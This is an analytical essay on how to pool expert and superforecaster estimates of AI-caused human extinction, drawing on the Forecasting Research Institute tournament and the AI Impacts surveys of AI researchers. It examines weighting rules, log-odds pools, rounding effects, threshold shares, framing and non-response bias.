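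Some evidence supports taking the lower extinction figure seriously. Among both experts and superforecasters, people with higher scores tended to give lower risk estimates, so the pattern isn't just a difference between the two groups. Karger and colleagues' journal article on the tournament also reports that people who were strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts. Someone who answers 20% partly because they believe most informed people say something similar is relying on agreement that doesn't exist. By contrast, the top superforecasters' median was about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. If they predicted the group's answer well on this question, they gave their lower estimates knowing that their peers were more worried.

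But a person can know a group's opinions without knowing much about AI. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, which could explain their whole advantage. Choosing the top fifth within each group stops this from favouring superforecasters over experts, but an expert who mixes with forecasters would probably still predict them better and might also have absorbed their views. The five experts may or may not fit that description.

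The link between high scores and low estimates may also depend partly on how the scorer measures distance. Suppose two participants each wrongly assume that everyone agrees with them. The first predicts 20% for both groups' medians, and the second predicts one in a million. In squared percentage points, their total errors are 674 and 9, so the first does about 74 times worse. In squared log-odds, the totals are 22 and 175, so the second does eight times worse. Reciprocal scores therefore depend on the choice of scale, just as pooling rules do.

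### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which was not statistically significant.

A gap that small hardly affects the pooled estimate. Suppose an analyst rewards accuracy generously, tripling a group's weight for each standard deviation of extra accuracy. A lead of 0.18 standard deviations then multiplies the weight by 3^0.18, or about 1.22, and gives the more accurate group 55% of the total weight. The pooled estimate for 2100 would be 1.19% if the AI experts had that lead and 0.97% if the superforecasters did.

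Weighting individuals by accuracy doesn't move the estimate in any clear direction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on various long-run risks and found correlations close to zero, none of them significant. The two could still be related, because with 169 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to count as significant, and 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real correlation look smaller. Still, an analyst has no evidence for raising or lowering the pooled estimate on grounds of general accuracy, and weighting by it would make the estimate less precise.

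This result also makes the 0.15% estimate from reciprocal scores harder to accept. If people who predict others' answers well gave lower estimates because they are better at forecasting the future, the people who were right about real events should probably have given lower estimates too, but so far they haven't.

Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts, more than five times the largest gap in accuracy between groups. For comparison, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

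Individual participants nonetheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm. The Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People who expect nothing unusual do well on such questions, so the results are a poor guide to who would recognise an exception as large as human extinction.

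### Weighting by the four AI questions

The groups did differ on AI. The 38 questions covered three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another question was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The next table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes, as published by the Forecasting Research Institute.

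| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold standard | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups were surprised, with average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6%, but the superforecasters were more surprised each time. If the four outcomes were independent, the analyst would multiply the ratios:

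(21.4 × 25 × 43.5 × 8.6)/(9.3 × 7.2 × 20.1 × 2.3) ≈ 65

Starting from equal weights, odds of 65 to 1 give the experts 98.5% of the weight. The log-odds pool for extinction by 2100 becomes:

0.985 × −3.48 + 0.015 × −5.57 = −3.51, or 2.9%

The arithmetic mean is 3.0%. Under either rule, the superforecasters have almost no influence left.

That is far too much to conclude from four questions, because the outcomes were not independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised all the scores. Anyone who saw the MATH results early would have raised their forecasts for the other three. Multiplying the ratios penalises the superforecasters four times for what was largely one mistake.

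At the opposite extreme, each group would think the Olympiad result could happen only if the other three outcomes happened too. Its probability for all four would then equal its probability for the Olympiad result, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the other group. The odds in favour of the experts would be 3.7 to 1.

A more flexible correction tempers the weights by raising the likelihood ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1/4 makes the four questions count as one typical question. If the evidence from any two of them has correlation ρ, the same reasoning used to reduce the effective number of people when they share errors gives λ = 1/(1 + 3ρ), so a correlation of 1/3 gives λ = 1/2.

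| Treatment of the AI questions | Odds favouring the experts | Experts' weight | Log-odds pool | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (λ = 0) | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1.07% | 1.69% |
| Count as one (λ = 1/4) | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Olympiad result implies the rest | 3.7 to 1 | 79% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Count as two (λ = 1/2) | 8 to 1 | 89% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Independent (λ = 1) | 65 to 1 | 98.5% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

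The rows that treat the four questions as roughly one piece of evidence seem the most reasonable, and they put the log-odds pool near 2%. No version can exceed 3%, the larger of the two medians being averaged, so the exact value of λ affects the pool less than it affects the odds. Moving from λ = 1/4 to full independence multiplies the odds by 23, to 65 to 1, but multiplies the log-odds pool by only 1.7.

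Another difficulty is that these four questions were chosen from 38. On green technology, superforecasters were closer to the truth than domain experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. An analyst who judged domain experts in general by those two questions would have given more weight to the superforecasters. The AI questions are arguably more relevant here because they are about AI, and an analyst could have picked them for that reason before knowing the results.

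More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If the two groups again start with equal weights, a yes would shift the weights to 9 to 1 in the experts' favour and raise the log-odds pool from 1.07% to 2.4%. A no would shift them to only 99 to 91 in the superforecasters' favour and lower the pool to 1.03%. Likelihood weights change much more after a surprising outcome than after an expected one, so they are slow to correct an expert group that is too alarmed.

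Humanity's survival to 2100 would be an even weaker test. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.62% probability and the AI experts gave it 97%, so survival would shift equal weights only to 50.7% for the superforecasters and 49.3% for the experts. Astral Codex Ten made the same point about the tournament, arguing that a person who survives to 2100 will have learned very little about which group was right.

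### Whether skill with benchmarks bears on extinction

Likelihood weights based on benchmarks assume that the group with the better model of AI progress also has the better model of extinction. The two are plausibly connected, because AI can't cause extinction by 2100 unless it first becomes very powerful, and a forecaster who underestimates the pace of progress will probably underestimate the chance of that. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many other superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, like that before earlier disappointments. Forecasters who gave low extinction estimates because of that suspicion now have less reason for them.

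But the groups disagreed more about extinction than about AI progress. Experts evidently gave more probability to very rapid early progress, but Astral Codex Ten quotes the organisers as finding "little or no separation between the groups" in their forecasts for 2030 on the same three language-model tests. Their extinction forecasts for 2100 differed by a factor of eight. When the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts.

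The survey after the tournament allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from views about progress. When participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the experts' median rose from 2% to 6% and the superforecasters' from 0.225% to 1%, which narrowed the gap in log-odds from 2.20 to 1.84. By this measure, doubts about its arrival account for about a sixth of the disagreement. When participants instead assumed transformative AI by 2070, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 1%, and about half of the gap disappeared. The survey defined transformative AI as AI in a world where economic output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. Under either assumption, much of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI exists, and benchmark scores from 2025 provide little evidence on that.

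An analyst who accepts this could keep the groups' weights equal and use their conditional answers instead. For survey respondents, the equal-group log-odds pool is 0.67% unconditionally, 1.7% assuming transformative AI and 2.5% assuming artificial general intelligence. The two conditional figures suit a reader who is sure that such systems will arrive by 2070, and a less certain reader should use a lower estimate. Both figures may also slightly overstate the risk from AI, because the conditional questions covered human extinction from any cause.

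## Means, medians and log-odds pools in the surveys of AI researchers

In the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was about 18%. A log-odds pool, approximated from the published distribution, gives about 6%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5%, the mean was 16% and the log-odds pool was about 5%. The median therefore doubled between the two surveys while the mean and the log-odds pool rose only slightly, so the apparent increase in researchers' concern depends on the rule.

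### The respondents and the questions

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at those conferences or at four other leading venues. Grace and colleagues report 18,459 working email addresses and 2,778 replies. Offering $50 raised the response rate substantially in a pilot, so they offered it to everyone. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

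AI Impacts published the results of the fourth survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people invited by mistake. They think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were 21 months old when published, so even the latest figures describe opinion at the end of 2024.

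In 2023, half the respondents saw the general version of the extinction question, a quarter saw the version about loss of control, and a quarter saw the version with a 100-year limit. Everyone also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The next table shows the key words of each question. All its figures are published except the 16.6%, which is the average of the three versions' published means, weighted by number of answers.

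| Decisive words | Survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "future AI advances" | 2024 | | 10% | 18.3% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
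| "future AI advances … within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| All three versions together | 2023 | 2,637 | | 16.6% |
| All three versions together | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |
| "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The loss-of-control version had a higher mean than the general one in both years, by 4.8 percentage points in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023. Logically, it should not be higher, because the general version covers every case that the narrower one does. If people's inability to control advanced AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it too. The 2023 gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance differences between the groups who saw each version. Naming a way for the disaster to happen may make it easier to imagine.

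The 100-year limit lowered the mean, as it should, but only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Either respondents expect most of the danger within a century or many paid little attention to the limit.

In 2023, the question about long-run outcomes gave a much lower mean than the others, even though it assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise the answers if it has any effect. The format may explain the difference, since a person with no idea might type 50% when a question has two possible answers but 20% when it has five. Only one respondent in ten put 25% or more on the worst outcome. Format can't explain why this mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9.0% in 2023, because the question stayed the same. Over that year, the general version's mean rose by half a percentage point.

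### Why the mean is three times the median

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reused the 1,321 individual answers to the general version from 2023. The middle 90% of these answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range of 19 percentage points. Since people favour round numbers, the lower and upper quartiles were very probably 1% and 20%.

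These percentiles show roughly who produces the mean. The lower half of the respondents all answered 5% or less, and half of those answered 1% or less. At most, the lower half can contribute

0.05 × 0% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 1.45 percentage points

to the mean of 16.2%. The next quarter of the respondents answered between 5% and 20%, so they can add at most 5 points. The top quarter must supply the remaining 9.75 points, which is 60% of the mean, and their own average must be at least 39%. If every one of them had answered 21%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean could not be more than 11.7%.

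On the log-odds scale, the same answers are nearly symmetrical. Quartiles of 1%, 5% and 20% become −4.60, −2.94 and −1.39, so the lower quartile is 1.65 below the median and the upper quartile is 1.56 above it. A log-odds pool should therefore be close to the median, as long as the lowest answers are not too extreme.

Kauk also asked 241 large language models the general version of the question, and their answers were much closer together. The middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The log-odds pool, approximated from the mean and standard deviation, is about 9%, so the choice of rule makes little difference for this group. The agreement is poor evidence about the risk itself because, as Kauk points out, the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts.

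### Log-odds pools under different treatments of 0% and 100%

Some of the researchers answered 0% and others 100%, so an analyst has to change or remove those answers before using the log-odds pool.

AI Impacts releases anonymized data, and the post *2022 ai expert survey results* encourages readers to download and analyze it themselves. The pools given here are approximations based on published summaries rather than individual answers. They come from two invented groups of 100 people whose round-number answers reproduce the published figures.

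| Answer | People in the 2023 group | People in the 2024 group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 6 |
| 1% | 14 | 13 |
| 2% | 6 | 5 |
| 5% | 19 | 15 |
| 10% | 11 | 14 |
| 20% | 9 | 11 |
| 25% | 0 | 3 |
| 30% | 7 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 11 |
| 70% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The 2023 group represents the general version. It has the correct median and 5th and 95th percentiles, the inferred quartiles, and a mean of 16.2%. Its standard deviation is 22.8 points, compared with the published 23. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for 2024. The second group matches these quartiles and the mean of 18.2% for all versions together.

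The number of respondents who answered zero is a guess. In 2023, at least 5% must have answered zero or close to it, and fewer than 25% can have done so if the lower quartile was 1%. The next table therefore uses three different numbers of zeros for 2023, with 18 people at 0.1% or below in every case. Each ceiling is as far below 100% as the floor is above 0%.

| Treatment of 0% and 100% | 2023, 5 zeros | 2023, 10 zeros | 2023, 18 zeros | 2024, 10 zeros |
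|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop both | 5.4% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| Replace with 0.1% and 99.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Replace with 0.01% and 99.99% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| Floor of one in a million | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Floor of one in a billion | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.49% | 1.9% |

Dropping the zeros raises the pool, as it did in the XPT. With 18 zeros it reaches 9.9%, twice the median.

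Floors of 0.1% and 0.01% seem the most reasonable for this survey. Respondents typed a percentage during a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes, so a person who entered 0 may only have meant a chance too small to bother writing down. The published summaries contain no answer close to the XPT's one in a hundred billion, which gave some support to a much lower floor in that tournament. With these two floors, the 2023 pool lies between 3.4% and 4.9%, and the mean is three to five times as high. In the XPT, the mean was 9 to 19 times as high as the pool because the low answers were much lower.

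Other sets of answers would also fit the 2023 percentiles, and with a floor of 0.1%, their log-odds pools would range from 2.1% to 13.8%. The invented group's pool falls inside that range because its answers are spread fairly evenly between the percentiles, which is plausible but unproven.

A quicker approximation averages the log-odds of the three quartiles. For the general version in 2023 it gives

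(−4.60 − 2.94 − 1.39)/3 = −2.98, or about 4.9%,

the same as the invented group with a floor of 0.1%. The quartile method also extends to the other two versions. Their published interquartile ranges suggest quartiles of 1%, 10% and 30% for the loss-of-control version, which give a pool of 7.3%, and quartiles of 0.1%, 5% and 20% for the 100-year version, which give 2.3%. By this estimate the time limit cuts the log-odds pool in half, although it lowers the mean by only a ninth. But the whole of that cut comes from one quartile moving from 1% to 0.1%, and a handful of people choosing a different round number could move it back.

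### How rounding makes the median stick and then jump

People estimating the risk of extinction from AI usually answer 1%, 5% or 10%, because few have a reason to choose a number like 6% or 8%. The median therefore nearly always equals one of those round numbers, and it can stay the same even when opinion shifts.

In the 2023 group, 57 of the 100 people answered 5% or less. Suppose people who said 5% switch to 10% one at a time. The first six switches leave the median at 5%. The seventh moves it to 7.5%, halfway between the two middle answers, and the eighth moves it to 10%. Together, the eight switches double the median but raise the mean only from 16.2% to 16.6% and the log-odds pool only from 4.9% to 5.2%. To lower the median to 2%, 13 people would have to switch from 5% to 1%.

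The median in the real survey seems to have made such a jump between 2023 and 2024. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, gives a median of 10% for the 1,489 answers to all three versions. According to Portfolio, 51% of those answers were 10% or higher. Depending on how that percentage was rounded, the median would have fallen below 10% if between 8 and 22 of the people who gave those higher answers had answered 5% instead.

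The mean for the three versions together rose modestly, from 16.6% to 18.2%, a difference of about twice its standard error if the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023. The log-odds pool rose by about a quarter, from 4.9% to 6.2%, if zeros were equally common in both years and the floor is 0.1%. "Slightly more worried" therefore describes the change better than "twice as worried", and part of the rise may come from the lower response rate.

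The 2024 median also lies further from the log-odds pool. In log-odds, the lower quartile of 1% is now 2.40 below the median of 10%, while the upper quartile of 25% is only 1.10 above it. The median has risen to the next round number but the lower quartile has not changed, so the low estimates keep the pool below the median.

Rounding also explains some of the differences between versions. In 2023, the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general version, but both would have been 5% if ten of the 661 respondents to the loss-of-control version had answered 5% instead of 10%. The means, 19.4% and 16.2%, better indicate how much the wording mattered.

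### Criticism of the framing and the sample

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its questions about extinction. It also put the survey in the context of effective altruism. Critics of that movement complain that its attention to speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

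The framing complaint is plausible. Someone who has never considered whether AI might end humanity has to produce a number on the spot, and being asked for one suggests that the possibility deserves it. Portfolio describes another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Both results can be true, since a researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. But the contrast shows that the AI Impacts figures are a poor guide to how often researchers think of extinction unprompted.

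AI Impacts replies that it tested the questions by having people think aloud while they answered. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. Comparing the two halves would directly test whether an early mention of extinction raises later answers.

The wording of the question evidently affects the answers, mostly those of people who give high ones. In 2023, the means for the four questions ran from 9.0% to 19.4%. The strongest evidence that wording matters little is that the median was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the fourth. Rounding weakens this evidence, because if many people choose 5%, questions can share that median even when the other answers differ a good deal. An analyst who reports only the mean should say which version of the question it comes from.

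AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter, because only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

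This defence works well for the median but less well for the mean. In an extreme case, the ten people with the highest answers in the 2023 group took part only because they were worried. Removing them leaves the median at 5% but lowers the mean from 16.2% to 10.2% and the log-odds pool from 4.9% to 3.1%. The actual effect must be smaller, since nobody supposes that every safety researcher gives a very high answer or that none of them belongs in the sample. Still, a group this small could noticeably raise the mean without changing the median, which is the figure AI Impacts defends.

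Other biases in the sample affect the estimates in both directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher, so including more of them would probably have raised the survey's estimates.

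AI Impacts also responds to the suspicion that it shaped the survey to please its funders. It says that money for this work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money is used to pay respondents to reduce bias in who takes part. Neither point proves the suspicion wrong, but critics can use the published wording and anonymized data to check the survey without having to trust the organisers' motives.

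A harder objection to answer is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller, since researchers who rarely work with small probabilities might use 5% for anything they consider unlikely but can't rule out. If all 19 people in the 2023 group who answered 5% really meant 0.1%, the median would drop to 1% and the log-odds pool would roughly halve, to 2.4%, but the mean would fall only from 16.2% to 15.3%. Conversely, people who write 50% may do so because they have no idea. Removing all nine people who answered 50% lowers the mean to 12.9% and the log-odds pool to 3.7%, and leaves the median at 5%.

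Grace and colleagues acknowledge the first of these problems, accepting that the question's format, which changed the public's answers so much in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, might also affect AI researchers, though less. But they note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. If 5% were only a careless way of writing "hardly any chance", further thought should have lowered people's answers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people who already consider the risk high have more reason to think about it.

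## Reporting the share of respondents above a threshold

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome like human extinction, depending on the question. This is a threshold share, the proportion of respondents whose probability is at or above a stated value. It counts people instead of averaging their answers, so answers of zero need no special treatment. But a small change in the question's wording can change the share substantially, and people who quote it often apply it to researchers who did not respond.

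### The curve behind a single share

If n people give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the share at threshold t is

S(t) = (number of people with pᵢ ≥ t)/n

Plotting S(t) for every t gives a curve that starts at 100% and falls as the threshold rises. The table shows five points on this curve for the general version of the 2023 extinction question, alongside results for the question about long-run effects.

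| Threshold | Extinction, general version | Limits implied by the percentiles | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% (approximated) | 75% to 95% | about 64% or more (inferred) |
| 5% | 62% (approximated) | 50% to 75% | 57.8% (published) |
| 10% | 47% (published) | | 37.8% (published) |
| 25% | 22% (approximated) | 5% to 25% | about 10% (published) |
| 50% | 16% (approximated) | 5% to 25% | about 10% or less (inferred) |

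The approximated figures come from the invented group of 100 people used earlier for the general version, with a correction. That group had only 43 people at 10% or above, but Grace and colleagues report 47%. Moving four people from 5% to 10% and one from 30% to 10% raises the share to 47% without changing the median, the quartiles or the mean of 16.2%. The log-odds pool, with zeros replaced by 0.1%, rises only from 4.9% to 5.0%.

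The median is the threshold at which the curve crosses one half. In the corrected group, 62 people answered 5% or more and 47 answered more than 5%, so the median is 5%.

The mean is the whole area under the curve, so a single point on the curve constrains it only loosely. If 47% of respondents answered 10% or higher, the mean could be anywhere from 4.7% (if all of them said exactly 10% and everyone else said zero) to about 52.3% (if all of them said 100% and everyone else said just below 10%). More points narrow the range. Given the three published shares for the long-run question, the mean must lie between 6.3% and 21%, and the published mean is 9.0%.

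Two groups can have nearly the same share of respondents above one threshold even when their answers are very different overall. About half of the 241 language models that Kauk questioned gave an estimate of 10% or more, close to the researchers' 47%. But at most about 5% of the models gave 25% or more, compared with roughly 22% of the researchers, and the models' mean was six percentage points lower.

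### What each kind of figure leaves out

A mean of 16.2% could result if about 16% of respondents were certain of disaster and the rest dismissed it. The 47% share at the 10% threshold rules that out and shows that concern is more widespread. Threshold shares can also be combined with other answers to show overlapping views that cannot be seen in a pooled probability. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues found that 48% of this group still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

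The share of respondents who answer 10% or higher is also the same whether someone meant one in a million or one in a trillion, a distinction that strongly affects the log-odds pool. But the share also doesn't change when a researcher revises an estimate without crossing the threshold, even from 10% to 90%.

A threshold share is unsuitable for a decision that weighs the size of a loss by its probability, because it measures how many respondents gave an estimate above some level, not how likely the loss is. "47% gave at least 10%" does not mean that the risk is 47% or 10%. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.7%, the lowest mean estimate compatible with the share.

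### From 38% to 51%

The range for 2023 comes from four questions. The next table lists the published shares and numbers of answers, along with the counts of people calculated from them.

| Question | Answers | Share at 10% or higher | People at 10% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 37.8% | 1,022 |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 41.2% | 270 |
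| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 47% | 621 |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 661 | 51.4% | 340 |

The 38% and the 51% come from different questions, so they are not the ends of a margin of error. Each has its own sampling error, about two percentage points either way for the long-run question and four for the loss-of-control version.

Each respondent saw at most one of the three versions of the extinction question, so the counts from the three versions can be added. In total, 1,231 of 2,637 respondents (46.7%) gave a probability of 10% or more, about four points below the 51% that Portfolio reported for 2024.

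Grace and colleagues report that, on the long-run question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although the median was 5% in both years.

### "At least 10%" and "more than 10%"

Many people answer exactly 10%, so the result depends heavily on whether the count includes them. In the corrected group of 100, 16 people gave that answer, 47 answered at least 10%, and 31 answered more than 10%. A headline writer could truthfully report "nearly half" or "fewer than a third" from the same answers. That 16-point gap is wider than the range between the four questions.

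The published paper words the threshold inconsistently. In the text of their extinction results, Grace and colleagues describe the 41% to 51% as respondents who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, but their abstract has "at least a 10% chance" and their chart has "10% or higher". The abstract and chart are right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control version was exactly 10%. If 51% of the people who saw that version had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

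Some surveys report the share of respondents above a threshold without saying what the threshold is. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. One person may call a 1% chance plausible while another may require 20%, so the 36% can't be placed on a curve of share against threshold.

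### How 48% became "half of AI researchers"

In the 2022 survey, 48% of the people who answered the long-run question gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin presented a version of the survey's findings to a much larger audience in a *New York Times* essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill, and We're Out of Blue Pills*. Harris and Raskin presented another version the same month in their talk *The A.I. Dilemma*.

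| Version | Event | Population | Share and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, long-run question | Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 559 people who answered | 48% gave at least 10% |
| Essay | Extinction or similar disempowerment | More than 700 people surveyed | Half gave at least 10% |
| Talk | Extinction through inability to control AI | AI researchers | Half gave at least 10% |
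| Essay's comparison with a plane | A crash that kills everyone on board | Engineers who built the plane | Half said 10% |

The essay rounded 48% to "half", but its other changes matter more. It replaced the event in the survey question and dropped the assumption about machine intelligence. It also implied that all 738 respondents had answered one extinction question, when 149 had seen the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version.

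"Half" may come from the loss-of-control version of the question rather than from the 48%. That version had a median of 10% in 2022, so at least half of the 162 respondents answered 10% or more. At least half also answered 10% or less, which sounds far calmer. The event described in the talk matches that version, except that it leaves out disempowerment. The essay's wording is closer to the general version, which had a median of 5%, so fewer than half of its respondents can have answered 10% or more.

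The most important change is narrowing the outcome to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and AI Impacts concedes that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. The share of respondents above the threshold for extinction alone is unknown, but it can't exceed the share for the broader event if respondents answered consistently.

The plane comparison also replaces the survey's respondents with engineers who know the plane because they built it. The survey invited authors from two conferences, whatever they worked on, and asked them about systems that did not exist.

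### Limits that assume nothing about the people who did not answer

The talk's phrase "AI researchers" includes people who ignored the invitation, and they were the large majority. Let r be the response rate, s the share among respondents and u the unknown share among everyone else. The share among all those invited is

S = r × s + (1 − r) × u

In 2022 the response rate was 17%, and 48% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If no non-respondent would have done so, the share among everyone invited is 0.17 × 48%, or about 8%. If all of them would have, it is 8% plus 83%, or about 91%. The gap between these limits always equals the non-response rate, regardless of how respondents answer.

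| Share among non-respondents (assumed) | Share among all invited in 2022 (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 24% | 28% |
| 40% | 41% |
| 48% | 48% |
| 100% | 91% |

These limits are still slightly too narrow, because only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the long-run question. If the other 179 also count as unknown, the limits become about 6% and 93%. Among the 738 respondents alone, the share could be from 36% to 61%. The apparent fall from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 could therefore be entirely due to unworried people quitting the 2022 survey partway through.

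For 2023, the same calculation with 18,459 working addresses gives limits of about 6% and 91% for the long-run question. For the 2024 survey, which had a response rate of 10% and a share of 51%, the limits are about 5% and 95%.

### Evidence on who took part

The true share is unlikely to be at either limit. The 2022 share would be below 10% only if no more than about 2% of non-respondents were at or above the threshold, compared with 48% of respondents. Narrowing the range requires judging how large a difference between the two groups is plausible.

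People who quit the 2023 survey partway through can't have changed its results much. AI Impacts notes that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. In its pessimistic case, where the least worried 5% left and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. Applied to the combined extinction questions, the same assumption lowers the share of respondents who gave 10% or more from 46.7% to about 42%. This argument doesn't apply to the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished.

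Another group of 492 people, 15% of everyone who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if they all quit because of disbelief and would have answered below 10%, the long-run share would fall only from 38% to 32%.

The people who never opened the survey are harder to assess. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. The shortage of highly cited authors seems harmless, since 59.0% of those who responded gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Time in the field may matter more, since the share was 48.0%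 among people with 20 years or more. The shortage of women has little effect because they were about a tenth of the people invited. Even if no woman gave a probability of 10% or more, weighting women by their share of invitations would lower the 38% figure for that threshold by little more than a percentage point.

The medians for industry and academia were both 5%, but this is less reassuring for industry than it looks, because a median of 5% is compatible with anywhere from zero to one half of respondents giving 10% or more. The same problem weakens one of the best arguments AI Impacts makes, that the median stays at 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. This supports the claim that the typical respondent gives 5%, but it does not show that nearly half of less engaged researchers would give 10% or more.

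A harsher test is to discard the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave 10% or more, the combined extinction share would be about 41% without them.

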